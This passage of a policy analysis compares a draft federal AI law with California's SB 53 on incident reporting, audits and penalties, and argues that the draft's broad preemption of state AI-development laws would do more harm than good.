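| Incidents in which nobody is hurt | Mostly excluded, apart from some cases of deception | Included, but with no clause on deception |
| Time to report most incidents | 15 days in California, 72 hours elsewhere | 15 days |
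| Outside audits | Illinois only, yearly from 2028 | Within a year of enactment, then every six months, by licensed auditors |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois | $1 million for each day of a violation |

The draft would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not require. Its daily penalties could add up to $30 million for a violation that lasted a month. But it would protect AI whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, not if they warned the government about something dangerous but legal. Bullock also doubts that officials could make a developer fix a problem that an auditor had found.

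Despite these flaws, Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaced state transparency, reporting and audit rules with federal ones on the same subjects. He calls the draft "net-negative" because its preemption is much broader. The draft defines development to include training, fine-tuning and safety testing before release, so it might block state laws on different subjects without replacing them. One law it might block is a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

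If Congress passed a broad preemption clause, states probably couldn't avoid it by rewording their laws. Bullock cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork. Congress had reserved the regulation of slaughterhouses for the federal government, and the court held that the sales ban effectively regulated them. California won the 2023 pork case partly because Congress had passed no such law about pig pens. States likewise have a fairly strong legal position on frontier AI now, but would have a weak one under a broad preemption clause.

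The draft exempts general laws, so California could still use them, and Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI could probably continue. The state could respond to an attack but would be much less able to require precautions before one.

The draft federal law would do the most harm by blocking laws that states haven't passed yet. If Congress enacted it in 2027, states could not pass new rules on AI development until 2030, even if models became much more dangerous. The Institute for Law & AI warns that when state safety laws fail, the likely result is a worse law or none. CSIS adds that state experiments should inform a federal law instead of being treated as an obstacle. Bullock found that the draft copies some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word, which supports that view.

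California's two new bills would be the first test of this trade. AB 1's power to suspend training and SB 27's caps on research computing clearly regulate development, so the draft would block them. The patchwork objection is also strongest against these bills, because a California cap on research computing would slow the development of models that people use in every other state. It would be better to give that power to a federal agency, but the Great American AI Act would not do so.
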